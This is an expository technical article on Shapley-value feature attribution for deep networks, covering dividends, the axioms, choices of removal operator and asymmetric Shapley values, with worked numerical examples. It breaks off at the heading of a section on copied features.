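# Variants of Shapley attribution for deep networks: asymmetric Shapley values, n-Shapley values and higher-order interactions

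## Shapley values and the pieces they share out

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a trained machine-learning model by assigning each feature a number, positive or negative, for its share in that output. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as a column in a table, a patch of an image or a word in a sentence. Shapley attribution sets these numbers with a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group can divide what they earn together. In outline, an analyst removes features from the model in every combination, records how the output changes each time, and divides the changes among the features by a fixed formula.

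Deep neural networks need such explanations more than most models do. A network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic, with up to billions of learned weights, and people can learn very little from the weights about any one input's role. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) traces the difficulty to the way the network compresses a large set of features into a single score for each class or token, which makes each feature's influence very hard to identify. The classical theory explains one such score at a time, though *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends it to models with several outputs.

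The American game theorist Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to solve a problem in game theory. The theory assumed that players could evaluate any prospect, but it gave them no way to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. Frye, Rowat and Feige note in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) that researchers have applied the rule to model predictions for decades. The rule became a standard tool after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published their SHAP method in 2017.

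### Features as players

A cooperative game consists of a set of players $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ and a value function $v$. Any subset $S$ of the players is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the amount it can earn without the others. In feature attribution, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local games, in which $v$ is the prediction for a single input, from global games, in which $v$ measures something like the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. The mathematics below is the same for both.

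Game theorists normally assume that an empty coalition earns nothing, so $v(\emptyset)=0$. But a model usually produces some output even when every feature is absent, such as its average prediction. Attributions therefore divide the difference $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

Most networks cannot accept an input with holes in it, so the analyst also has to decide what "absent" means. The analyst can put a fixed baseline value in the place of a missing feature, or average the output over values drawn from data, with or without regard to the features that are still known. The simplest choice, a baseline of 0, is enough for a small example:

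$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=2x_1+4x_1x_2+6x_1x_2x_3,\qquad x=(1,1,1).$$

The model's output at this input is 12. Feature 1 has an effect of its own, features 1 and 2 have a joint effect, and so do all three features together. Three features form eight coalitions, and each value of $v$ comes from evaluating $f$ once with the missing features set to zero. The last column of the table lists the dividends, which are discussed later.

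| Coalition $S$ | Input to the model | $v(S)$ | Dividend $m(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 12 | 6 |

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in value when $i$ joins:

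$$\Delta_i v(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

Feature 2 adds 0 when no other feature is known, 4 when only feature 1 is known, 0 when only feature 3 is known, and 10 when both are known. Because the amount depends on which other features are known, an attribution rule has to combine these four numbers.

### Averaging over orderings

Shapley's rule is to let the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and to credit each with the marginal contribution it makes on arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Write $\pi$ for an ordering of the players and $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of players that come before $i$ in it. The Shapley value of $i$ is

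$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orderings and each has the same weight. Three features have six orderings:

| Order of arrival | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 | Credit to feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
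| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Every row sums to 12, because the contributions along an ordering are the successive changes in value from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$. The averages therefore also sum to 12. But the split between features varies a lot with the ordering. Feature 1 gets all 12 if it comes last and only 2 if it comes first.

Many orderings place the same set of players before $i$, and one can group them. Exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orderings have the set $S$ in front of $i$, which gives an equivalent formula over subsets:

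$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. For feature 1 the sum is $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac16\cdot 6+\tfrac16\cdot 2+\tfrac13\cdot 12=6$, as before. Each coalition size gets the same total weight, so the weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, because there are fewer of them.

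### Four axioms

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show what can go wrong with a more obvious rule than the Shapley value. They take a three-player game in which the full team earns 8, and value each player at the average worth of the coalitions that include that player. The results are 4.25, 5 and 6, which sum to 15.25, almost twice the amount to be divided. Player 1's score would also rise if player 2 became more productive, even though player 1 adds exactly 1 to any coalition.

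People usually defend the Shapley value by arguing that it avoids such faults and is the only rule that meets four conditions at once.

Efficiency requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output with all features present and its output with all features removed: $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

Linearity requires that if a value function is a weighted sum $\alpha u+\beta v$ of two games, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for $u$ and $v$. For an ensemble that averages the scores of two networks, one can explain each network separately and average the explanations.

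The null axiom requires that a feature with no effect on the output receive zero attribution. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.

Symmetry requires two features that are interchangeable in $v$ to get the same score, whatever else the analyst may know about them. Formally, if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.

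Authors list the axioms differently. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's original list had three, because a single axiom covered both efficiency and null players.

The efficiency axiom excludes the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and gives equal weight to every subset rather than to every ordering. In the running example, the Banzhaf values are 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5. They satisfy linearity, null and symmetry, but they sum to 10.5, which leaves 1.5 of the model's output unexplained.

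### Discrete derivatives and dividends

The averaging formula works with one feature at a time, although the example plainly contains effects that belong to groups. To isolate them, one needs a measure of what features do jointly. For two features $i$ and $j$, and a coalition $C$ that contains neither, the discrete derivative is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(C)=\left[v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{j\})\right]-\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right].$$

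It equals the marginal contribution of $i$ when $j$ is present minus its marginal contribution when $j$ is absent. A positive result means that each feature raises the contribution of the other, and a negative one that they partly duplicate each other. If the result is 0 the two simply add up, at least in the presence of $C$. For a group $S$ of any size, with $C$ disjoint from it, the definition generalises to an alternating sum:

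$$\Delta_S v(C)=\sum_{K\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S\setminus K|}\,v(C\cup K).$$

The discrete derivative depends on $C$. In the running example, the discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is $6-2-0+0=4$ when feature 3 is absent and $12-2-0+0=10$ when it is present. The difference of 6 is the discrete derivative of all three features together.

The dividend of a group is its discrete derivative when every other feature is absent, $m(S)=\Delta_S v(\emptyset)$. The economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends, which mathematicians call the Möbius transform of $v$. *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes the dividend as the part of $v$ that the members of a group create jointly and that no smaller group within it creates. One can compute dividends from the bottom up, by subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets from $v(S)$. Feature 1 alone has a dividend of 2. The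 pair {1, 2} has a value of 6, so its dividend is 6 − 2 = 4. The full set has a value of 12, so its dividend is 12 − 2 − 4 = 6. All other dividends are 0.

These are the coefficients of the model, which is no accident: with a baseline of 0 and an input of all ones, each product term of $f$ switches on exactly when all its variables are present. Adding the pieces back together returns the value function,

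$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T),$$

and the dividends are the only numbers for which this holds for every $S$. Nothing has gone missing at this stage. The eight dividends carry the same information as the eight values of $v$, sorted by the group responsible.

Dividends can be negative. In a 1967 paper, Shapley considers traders who each own one glove, left or right. A pair sells for one dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. Suppose two traders own right gloves and one owns a left glove. Each owner of a right glove can form a pair with the owner of the left glove, so those two coalitions have a dividend of 1 each. All three together still earn only one dollar, so the trio's dividend is $1-1-1=-1$. This negative dividend corrects for the two right gloves being redundant. The owner of the left glove gets a Shapley value of 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. The same pattern arises in a network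 that needs one cue plus either of two duplicate cues.

### How the Shapley value divides a dividend

There is a short way to get to those fractions. A marginal contribution is a sum of dividends: when $i$ joins a coalition $C$, it completes every group that consists of $i$ and some members of $C$, and

$$\Delta_i v(C)=\sum_{S\subseteq C}m(S\cup\{i\}).$$

Now follow a single dividend through a random ordering. The dividend of a group $A$ becomes available only once all of $A$ has arrived, so the whole of it goes to whichever member comes last. When all orderings are equally likely, each member of $A$ has the same chance, $1/|A|$, of being that one. On average each member collects an equal share:

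$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{A\ni i}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) reaches the same result by algebra, with the remark that the weight of an interaction in the Shapley value is inversely proportional to its order, meaning the number of features in it. For the running example the calculation takes one line per feature:

- Feature 1: $2+\tfrac{4}{2}+\tfrac{6}{3}=6$.
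- Feature 2: $\tfrac{4}{2}+\tfrac{6}{3}=4$.
- Feature 3: $\tfrac{6}{3}=2$.

Dividends also explain why only one rule satisfies the four axioms. Gevaert and Saeys give the proof, which goes back to Pradeep Dubey in 1975. It starts with the simplest game for a group $R$, in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains all of $R$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $R$ never change what a coalition earns, so the null axiom fixes their value at 0. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts sum to 1, which gives each member $1/|R|$. Every game with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of these simple games, with the dividends as weights, so linearity determines the value of every player in every game. In the running example the weights are 2, 4 and 6, which gives the three lines above.

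The proof is sound, but it establishes less about explanations than people often assume. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue that the axioms constrain only how one aggregates the values of $v$, and not the choice of $v$, which in their view matters more. The example supports their argument. If the analyst replaces missing features with 1 instead of 0, every coalition has the value 12 and every Shapley value is 0, for the same model at the same input. All four axioms hold in both cases. Il Idrissi and colleagues would keep efficiency, since it ties the attributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain, but they regard the other axioms as weak grounds for preferring one explanation to another.

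### What the numbers 6, 4 and 2 leave out

A second model, $g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=6x_1+4x_2+2x_3$, has no interactions. At the same input and with the same baseline, its output is 12 and its only nonzero dividends are 6, 4 and 2 for the single features. These are also its Shapley values. They are the same as those of $f$, so the attributions alone cannot distinguish the two models.

$f$ and $g$ behave quite differently. Setting $x_1$ to 0 reduces the output of $f$ from 12 to 0, because every term contains $x_1$, but reduces the output of $g$ only to 6. Setting $x_3$ to 0 reduces the output of $f$ by half and that of $g$ by a sixth. With only feature 2 present, $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs 4. Reading the Shapley value of feature 3 as the loss from removing it would therefore be correct for $g$ but would understate the loss for $f$ by a factor of three.

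*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of models, $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$. At the input (1, 1, 1), with removed features averaged over independent data of mean zero, both have Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1. Yet in the second model, increasing $x_2$ from this input changes the output twice as much as increasing $x_1$ by the same amount. Such pairs must exist because Shapley values reduce a game's dividends to fewer numbers. Excluding the empty set, a three-player game has seven dividends, which are reduced to three Shapley values. With ten features, 1,023 dividends are reduced to ten values.

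An equal split can also cancel an effect. Kumar and colleagues imagine an admissions model that uses only gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, and admits applicants whose score $g+d-2gd$ is above 0. An applicant with $g=1$ and $d=1$ scores 0 and is rejected. With the same kind of averaging as before, gender and department each have a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −2. Each feature takes half of the pair's dividend, so its Shapley value is $1-1=0$. A reader of this explanation would conclude that gender played no part, but the same applicant with $g=-1$ would score 2 and be admitted.

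Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but the mechanism is general. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that individual Shapley values are not enough to tell whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions, and that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign. The ambiguity disappears only when all groups of two or more features have zero dividends, so that the features' contributions add up without interactions. Each feature's marginal contribution is then the same for every coalition, so any weighted average of those contributions, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, gives the same result.

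Kumar and colleagues suggest reporting a residual next to each Shapley value. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. All three residuals would be zero for $g$ and nonzero for $f$. A nonzero residual is a useful warning, but a single residual does not identify the groups responsible.

Researchers have modified the Shapley value in three ways. Frye and colleagues no longer treat all orderings of the features as equally likely, so a feature known to be a cause can come before its effects and receive a different share of the dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values add scores for pairs, triples and larger groups of features, up to the point where every dividend has its own score. Others, including Gevaert and Saeys, and Fumagalli and colleagues, work with general rules for scoring groups of any size, in which the Shapley value is the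 special case for groups of one.

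## What it means to remove a feature from a network

All three modifications take the value function $v$ as given, but $v$ depends on how the analyst fills in the missing features. The rule for filling them in, called the removal operator, turns the model into a function of only the features in $S$. Researchers disagree about which rule to use.

### Four removal operators

Let $x_S$ be the values of the known features, $\bar S$ the set of removed features, and $X$ a random draw from the data. Baseline removal, which the running example used with a baseline of 0, puts fixed values $b$ in place of the removed features:

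$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal removal averages over values of the removed features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right].$$

To estimate this average, the analyst takes a set of background examples, copies the removed features' values from each in turn, and averages the outputs. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that the result is an average of baseline games, one per background example, and that by linearity its Shapley values are the average of theirs. In the running example, one background example of zeros and one of ones give Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1. These are half the earlier scores because every feature scores zero against the baseline of ones.

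Conditional removal averages only over cases that agree with the known features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

Causal removal replaces observing the known features with setting them:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right].$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator, which represents setting a variable from outside. Doing so changes the variable's effects but gives no information about its causes. To compute the result, the analyst must assume a causal graph of the data, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, use this operator.

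The operators sometimes give the same result. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that conditional and marginal removal are equal when the features are independent, and that marginal removal equals baseline removal at the mean when the model is linear. If the features are independent, marginal removal also equals baseline removal at the mean for models whose terms are products of different features, such as the running example. If the example's three features were independent with mean 0, all three operators would give 6, 4 and 2.

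An analyst can instead remove a feature by retraining, which means deleting its column from the dataset, training a new model on the rest, and comparing the two models' performance. Gevaert and Saeys point out that the result describes the learning algorithm rather than any one trained model. A new network can often make up for a missing column with a correlated one, so performance may hardly drop even when the original network depends heavily on that column.

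### A feature the model does not use

The operators can give different attributions even with only two inputs. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation $s$. At the point to be explained, (0, 1), the output and the average output are both 0, so the two attributions must sum to 0.

| Removal operator | $v(\{2\})$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
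| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | $s$ | $-s/2$ | $+s/2$ |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | $s$ | $-s/2$ | $+s/2$ |

The other three coalitions have a value of 0 in every row. Under conditional removal, learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to $s$. Feature 2 therefore contributes $s$ if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, which averages to $s/2$. Feature 1 gets $-s/2$, because its arrival after feature 2 brings the expectation back down to 0. (Gevaert and Saeys, who use this example, print $-s/2$ for $x_2$, but their own formula gives $+s/2$.)

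This is consistent with the null axiom, even though $x_2$ has no effect on $f$, because the axiom concerns the game $v$. Under conditional removal, feature 2 changes $v$ from 0 to $s$ when it joins the empty coalition. Gevaert and Saeys therefore define a separate "functional null" axiom, which requires a score of 0 for any feature that the model does not depend on. Marginal and baseline removal satisfy this axiom, but conditional removal does not.

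Symmetry can also hold for the game but fail for the model, even with marginal removal. The model $x_1+x_2$ treats its two features alike, but at the input (2, 2) they receive different scores if their averages differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, don't consider this a flaw. They argue that a value farther from its mean does more to explain why the output is unusual.

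### Two meanings of "interventional"

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a conditional expectation, but the estimation method they proposed computes a marginal expectation, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*. Lundberg and Lee justified this as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectation is itself the right definition.

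They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but an analyst can change a number without changing the object. Each true feature determines its own input, and the inputs together determine the output. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is exactly the marginal average. Deriving this requires no knowledge of how the true features influence one another.

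Many papers and software packages call marginal removal "interventional SHAP" because it intervenes on the network's inputs, not on the data's causal graph. Suppose an analyst sets a person's education to "doctorate" in a model of income. Marginal removal draws the person's occupation from the whole population, regardless of education. Causal removal lets occupation change in response, provided the assumed graph has an arrow from education to occupation. Gevaert and Saeys reserve the word "interventional" for causal removal, so readers have to check the formula to see which operation the term refers to.

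### The dispute between marginal and conditional removal

Janzing and colleagues assume that an attribution should describe the function that the computer evaluates. An input that the function does not use cannot affect the output, so it should get nothing. Conditional removal can violate this requirement. In their example, two binary features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is $f=x_1$. When both features are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average, and conditional removal gives 1/4 to each feature, even though the model does not use $x_2$.

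They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the true attribution of a feature to be its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Marginal removal came closer to this standard on simulated data with three and ten features, and on motion data from smartphones. But for a linear model, this standard is identical to the Shapley value under marginal removal. The experiments therefore measure how far conditional removal departs from marginal removal, and cannot show which is right.

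Frye and colleagues object to the inputs that marginal removal creates. In their census data, it can combine a person's known marital status of "never married" with the relationship "husband" taken from someone else. Such an input lies off the data manifold, the region where real cases occur. Training doesn't ensure that a network's outputs there are sensible, but they enter the average like any others. Jullum and colleagues also think a model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

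The problem also allows deliberate deception. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) recounts a 2020 result by Slack and colleagues, who showed that one can manipulate a model's Shapley explanations by training a new model that differs from the original only off the data manifold. The altered model is a different function, as defenders of marginal removal can point out, but that is little help to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats real people.

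The choice between marginal and conditional removal changes the explanation of a neural network that Frye and colleagues trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Under marginal removal, marital status received more credit than relationship. The two features are tightly correlated, and under conditional removal their scores were equal. The marginal scores show that the network's output depends more directly on marital status, while the conditional scores show that the two features are about equally informative about the prediction.

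*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) traces the disagreement to two purposes and supports this with three experiments. Marginal removal gives attributions that are true to the model, which are needed to understand how a particular model behaves. Someone who uses the model to learn about the world needs attributions that are true to the data, and may prefer conditional removal.

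Chen and colleagues repeated the unused-feature example with real data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of 0, while conditional removal gave it some importance and reduced that of the other features. They consider conditional removal useful for detecting when a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, which can happen even after developers have excluded that feature. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports such hidden dependence in a model of census income.

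One test used a logistic regression trained to predict loan defaults among a bank's customers. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were set to their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much more with the ranking from marginal removal. The test favours marginal removal by design, because setting a feature to its average in this model changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value.

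The third experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional removal identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal removal. But marginal removal did about as well as this when applied to an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional estimates took six hours on a laptop.

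Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, though they consider marginal removal best for most explanations of models. They base their argument on linear models, and a network's outputs can be far more erratic than a linear model's on inputs off the data manifold.

Researchers have still not agreed on which kind of removal to use. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described marginal removal as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called conditional removal standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends conditional removal but grants that marginal removal has a principled causal interpretation. It also notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based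 models, use marginal removal by default.

As a compromise, Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density of the completed input, so that impossible combinations of feature values get little weight. However, the attributions then add up to a difference in density-weighted outputs and no longer explain the prediction itself.

A user study gives little reason to expect that a better removal operator alone will improve decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value on logistic regressions and tree-based models, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Marginal removal agreed closely with a variant that draws each missing feature separately, while conditional removal spread credit over more features and was more sensitive to small changes in the input. No version made the participants'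 decisions more accurate, but conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for images and language.

### Learning the conditional average

Marginal removal requires only a sample of data, but conditional removal requires knowing how the missing features depend on the known ones for every coalition. This is difficult because few or no past cases match a given set of values exactly, especially when there are many features. Jullum and colleagues divide the solutions into two families.

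Monte Carlo methods estimate the conditional distribution of the missing features given the known ones, draw values from it, and average the model's outputs. To estimate the distribution, the analyst may assume that the data are normally distributed, give more weight to past cases that resemble the known values, or train a generative network to generate the missing values.

Regression methods skip the completions and predict the model's output directly from the known features. They rely on the fact that the conditional average is the function $g$ that minimises the squared error

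$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(X)-g(X_S)\right)^2\right].$$

A separate regression for each coalition would be impractical for a network with many inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* instead trains one surrogate model on inputs with randomly chosen features masked, so that it can handle any coalition. Both approaches use a second model to explain the first, and the second model's errors end up in the attributions.

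### Pixels, words and tokens

With images and text, analysts mostly use some form of baseline removal, in which they paint patches of an image black or grey, or replace words with a placeholder. But a black patch is itself a visible pattern, and a network may respond to it. *Threading the Needle* gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many black pixels as dogs. The explanation for a picture of a dog would then partly describe the classifier's reaction to black pixels.

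Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show such a distortion in a medical setting. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Over many scans, the errors were systematically biased towards "healthy". A Shapley value computed from these outputs would count irrelevant patches as evidence for a tumour, because restoring them restores the diagnosis.

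One can replace the missing parts with realistic content, retrain the network on masked inputs, or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation: they leave the network unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. On brain scans, this improved SHAP explanations on a standard test of whether the top-ranked features are enough to preserve the original prediction. However, the explanations then describe the adjusted model rather than the network alone.

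Transformers also let an analyst leave tokens out entirely. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows images that vision transformers still classified correctly with some patches left out. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete grid of pixels, and it misclassified masked versions of the same images. Together with the brain scans, these examples suggest that much of the distortion comes from the black patches rather than the missing information.

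*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for models that answer questions about images. It removes tokens by setting the attention mask to zero at their positions, which prevents the rest of the network from drawing on them. The players are the words or word fragments of the question and groups of image patches, while the instructions and formatting stay in every coalition. The value function measures how far a coalition moves the answer towards the one the model would give from the text alone.

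The resulting Shapley values are used to calculate a score for how much each answer relies on text instead of the image. Across nine models, accuracy on a benchmark for this bias was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The attributions are clearly related to the models' errors, but this result does not separate the effect of attention masking from that of the unusual value function.

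## Asymmetric Shapley values: giving up equal treatment

The symmetry axiom makes the Shapley value weight every ordering of the features equally, whichever removal operator an analyst chooses. Frye and colleagues drop the axiom so that analysts can include what they know about causes and effects in the data in an explanation.

### The case against symmetry

Under conditional removal, two features are interchangeable in $v$ when they carry the same information about the model's output, whatever other features are known. Frye and colleagues observe that, unless the features are uninformative about the output, this usually happens because each determines the other exactly. Suppose a dataset records a cause $x_1$ and an effect $x_2$ that is an exact copy of it. Both predict the output equally well, so symmetry gives them equal scores. But an analyst who knows that $x_1$ produces $x_2$ may want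 to give $x_1$ all the credit.

The argument covers a fairly narrow case. If $x_2$ were a coarser version of $x_1$, such as an age group instead of an age, and the model's output depended on the lost detail, the two features would not be interchangeable and the axiom would not apply to them. The broader complaint is that the Shapley value would still divide credit between them without regard to which came first.

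Game theorists had raised similar doubts long before. *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) considers two players who earn one unit together and nothing apart. The Shapley value gives each half, but one player may have to work harder or may represent a larger constituency, and $v$ includes neither fact. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "copier attack" on schemes that pay people for contributing data. Someone who copies another contributor's work can take part of that contributor's pay, because symmetry treats the copy and the original alike.

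### Unequal weights for the orderings

An asymmetric Shapley value, or ASV, replaces the equal weights with any probability distribution over orderings. Let $w(\pi)\ge 0$ be the probability of ordering $\pi$, with all the probabilities summing to 1. The ASV of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of features that come before $i$. Setting $w(\pi)=1/n!$ for every ordering gives back the Shapley value.

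The other three axioms still hold. Along any single ordering, the credits sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, they are linear in $v$, and a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero credit. A weighted average over orderings keeps all three properties, whatever the weights.

Most distributions over orderings have no causal meaning. If $i$ precedes $j$ in every ordering with positive weight, the score of $i$ measures its effect before $j$ is known, and the score of $j$ measures what it adds once $i$ is known. Frye and colleagues propose two distributions based on this.

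The distal choice favours root causes. It gives equal weight to all orderings in which every known cause, direct or indirect, comes before its effects, and no weight to the rest. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) defines the permitted orderings as the topological orderings of a causal graph. The proximate choice favours immediate causes by reversing the rule, so that effects come before their causes. A root cause then gets credit only for what it adds after its effects are known. Frye and colleagues use this in a test for discrimination.

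Neither choice requires a complete causal graph. An analyst who knows no causal relations has no reason to exclude any ordering, and the ASV equals the Shapley value. If the known relations form a single chain through all the features, only one ordering remains. Most applications fall between these two cases. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) gives an example with four players, $G$, $D$, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and one requirement, that $G$ come before $D$. This leaves 12 of the 24 orderings. $G$ comes first in half of them, $D$ never does, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ each come first in a quarter, as they would without the requirement. The analyst doesn't need to evaluate the model on the four of the 16 coalitions that contain $D$ without $G$, because they never form.

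The running example, $f=2x_1+4x_1x_2+6x_1x_2x_3$ with a baseline of 0, gives very different scores under these choices:

| Assumed relations and choice | Permitted orderings | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | all six | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 causes 2, distal | 1,2,3; 1,3,2; 3,1,2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 causes 2, proximate | 2,1,3; 2,3,1; 3,2,1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 causes 2 and 2 causes 3, distal | 1,2,3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
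| 1 causes 2 and 2 causes 3, proximate | 3,2,1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Every row sums to 12. But the distal choice, which should favour causes, reduces the score of feature 1 from 6 to 2.

### The last to arrive takes the dividend

Dividends explain this result. As with the Shapley value, each dividend in any one ordering goes wholly to the last-arriving member of its group. Averaging over orderings with the weights $w$ gives

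$$\phi_i^{w}(v)=\sum_{A\ni i}m(A)\cdot\Pr\nolimits_w(i\text{ arrives last in }A).$$

With equal weights, the probability is $1/|A|$. Dehez (2015) uses the rule in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* to show that the credits along any ordering are one way of distributing the dividends. Kalai and Samet's proofs rely on the same notion of a player who is "last for" a coalition.

In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives dividends of 2, 4 and 6 to features 1, 2 and 3, respectively. In the order 3, 2, 1, feature 1 receives all 12 because it arrives last in every group it belongs to. If the analyst knows only that feature 1 causes feature 2, three orderings are permitted. Feature 2 receives the pair's dividend in all three and the trio's dividend in two, so its score is $4+\tfrac23\cdot 6=8$.

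A feature that comes first therefore loses its share of every positive dividend and avoids its share of every negative one. Under the distal choice, a cause gains credit when it duplicates information in its effects, and loses credit when the model combines it with them to produce something extra. Dehez reports that Guillermo Owen noticed a similarly surprising result in game theory in 1968. Giving a player more weight, which makes late arrival more likely, can reduce that player's payoff. Monderer, Samet and Shapley later proved that this cannot happen in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, and that it can happen in all others. The running example is a convex game, so feature 1 can only lose by arriving earlier.

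### A copied feature

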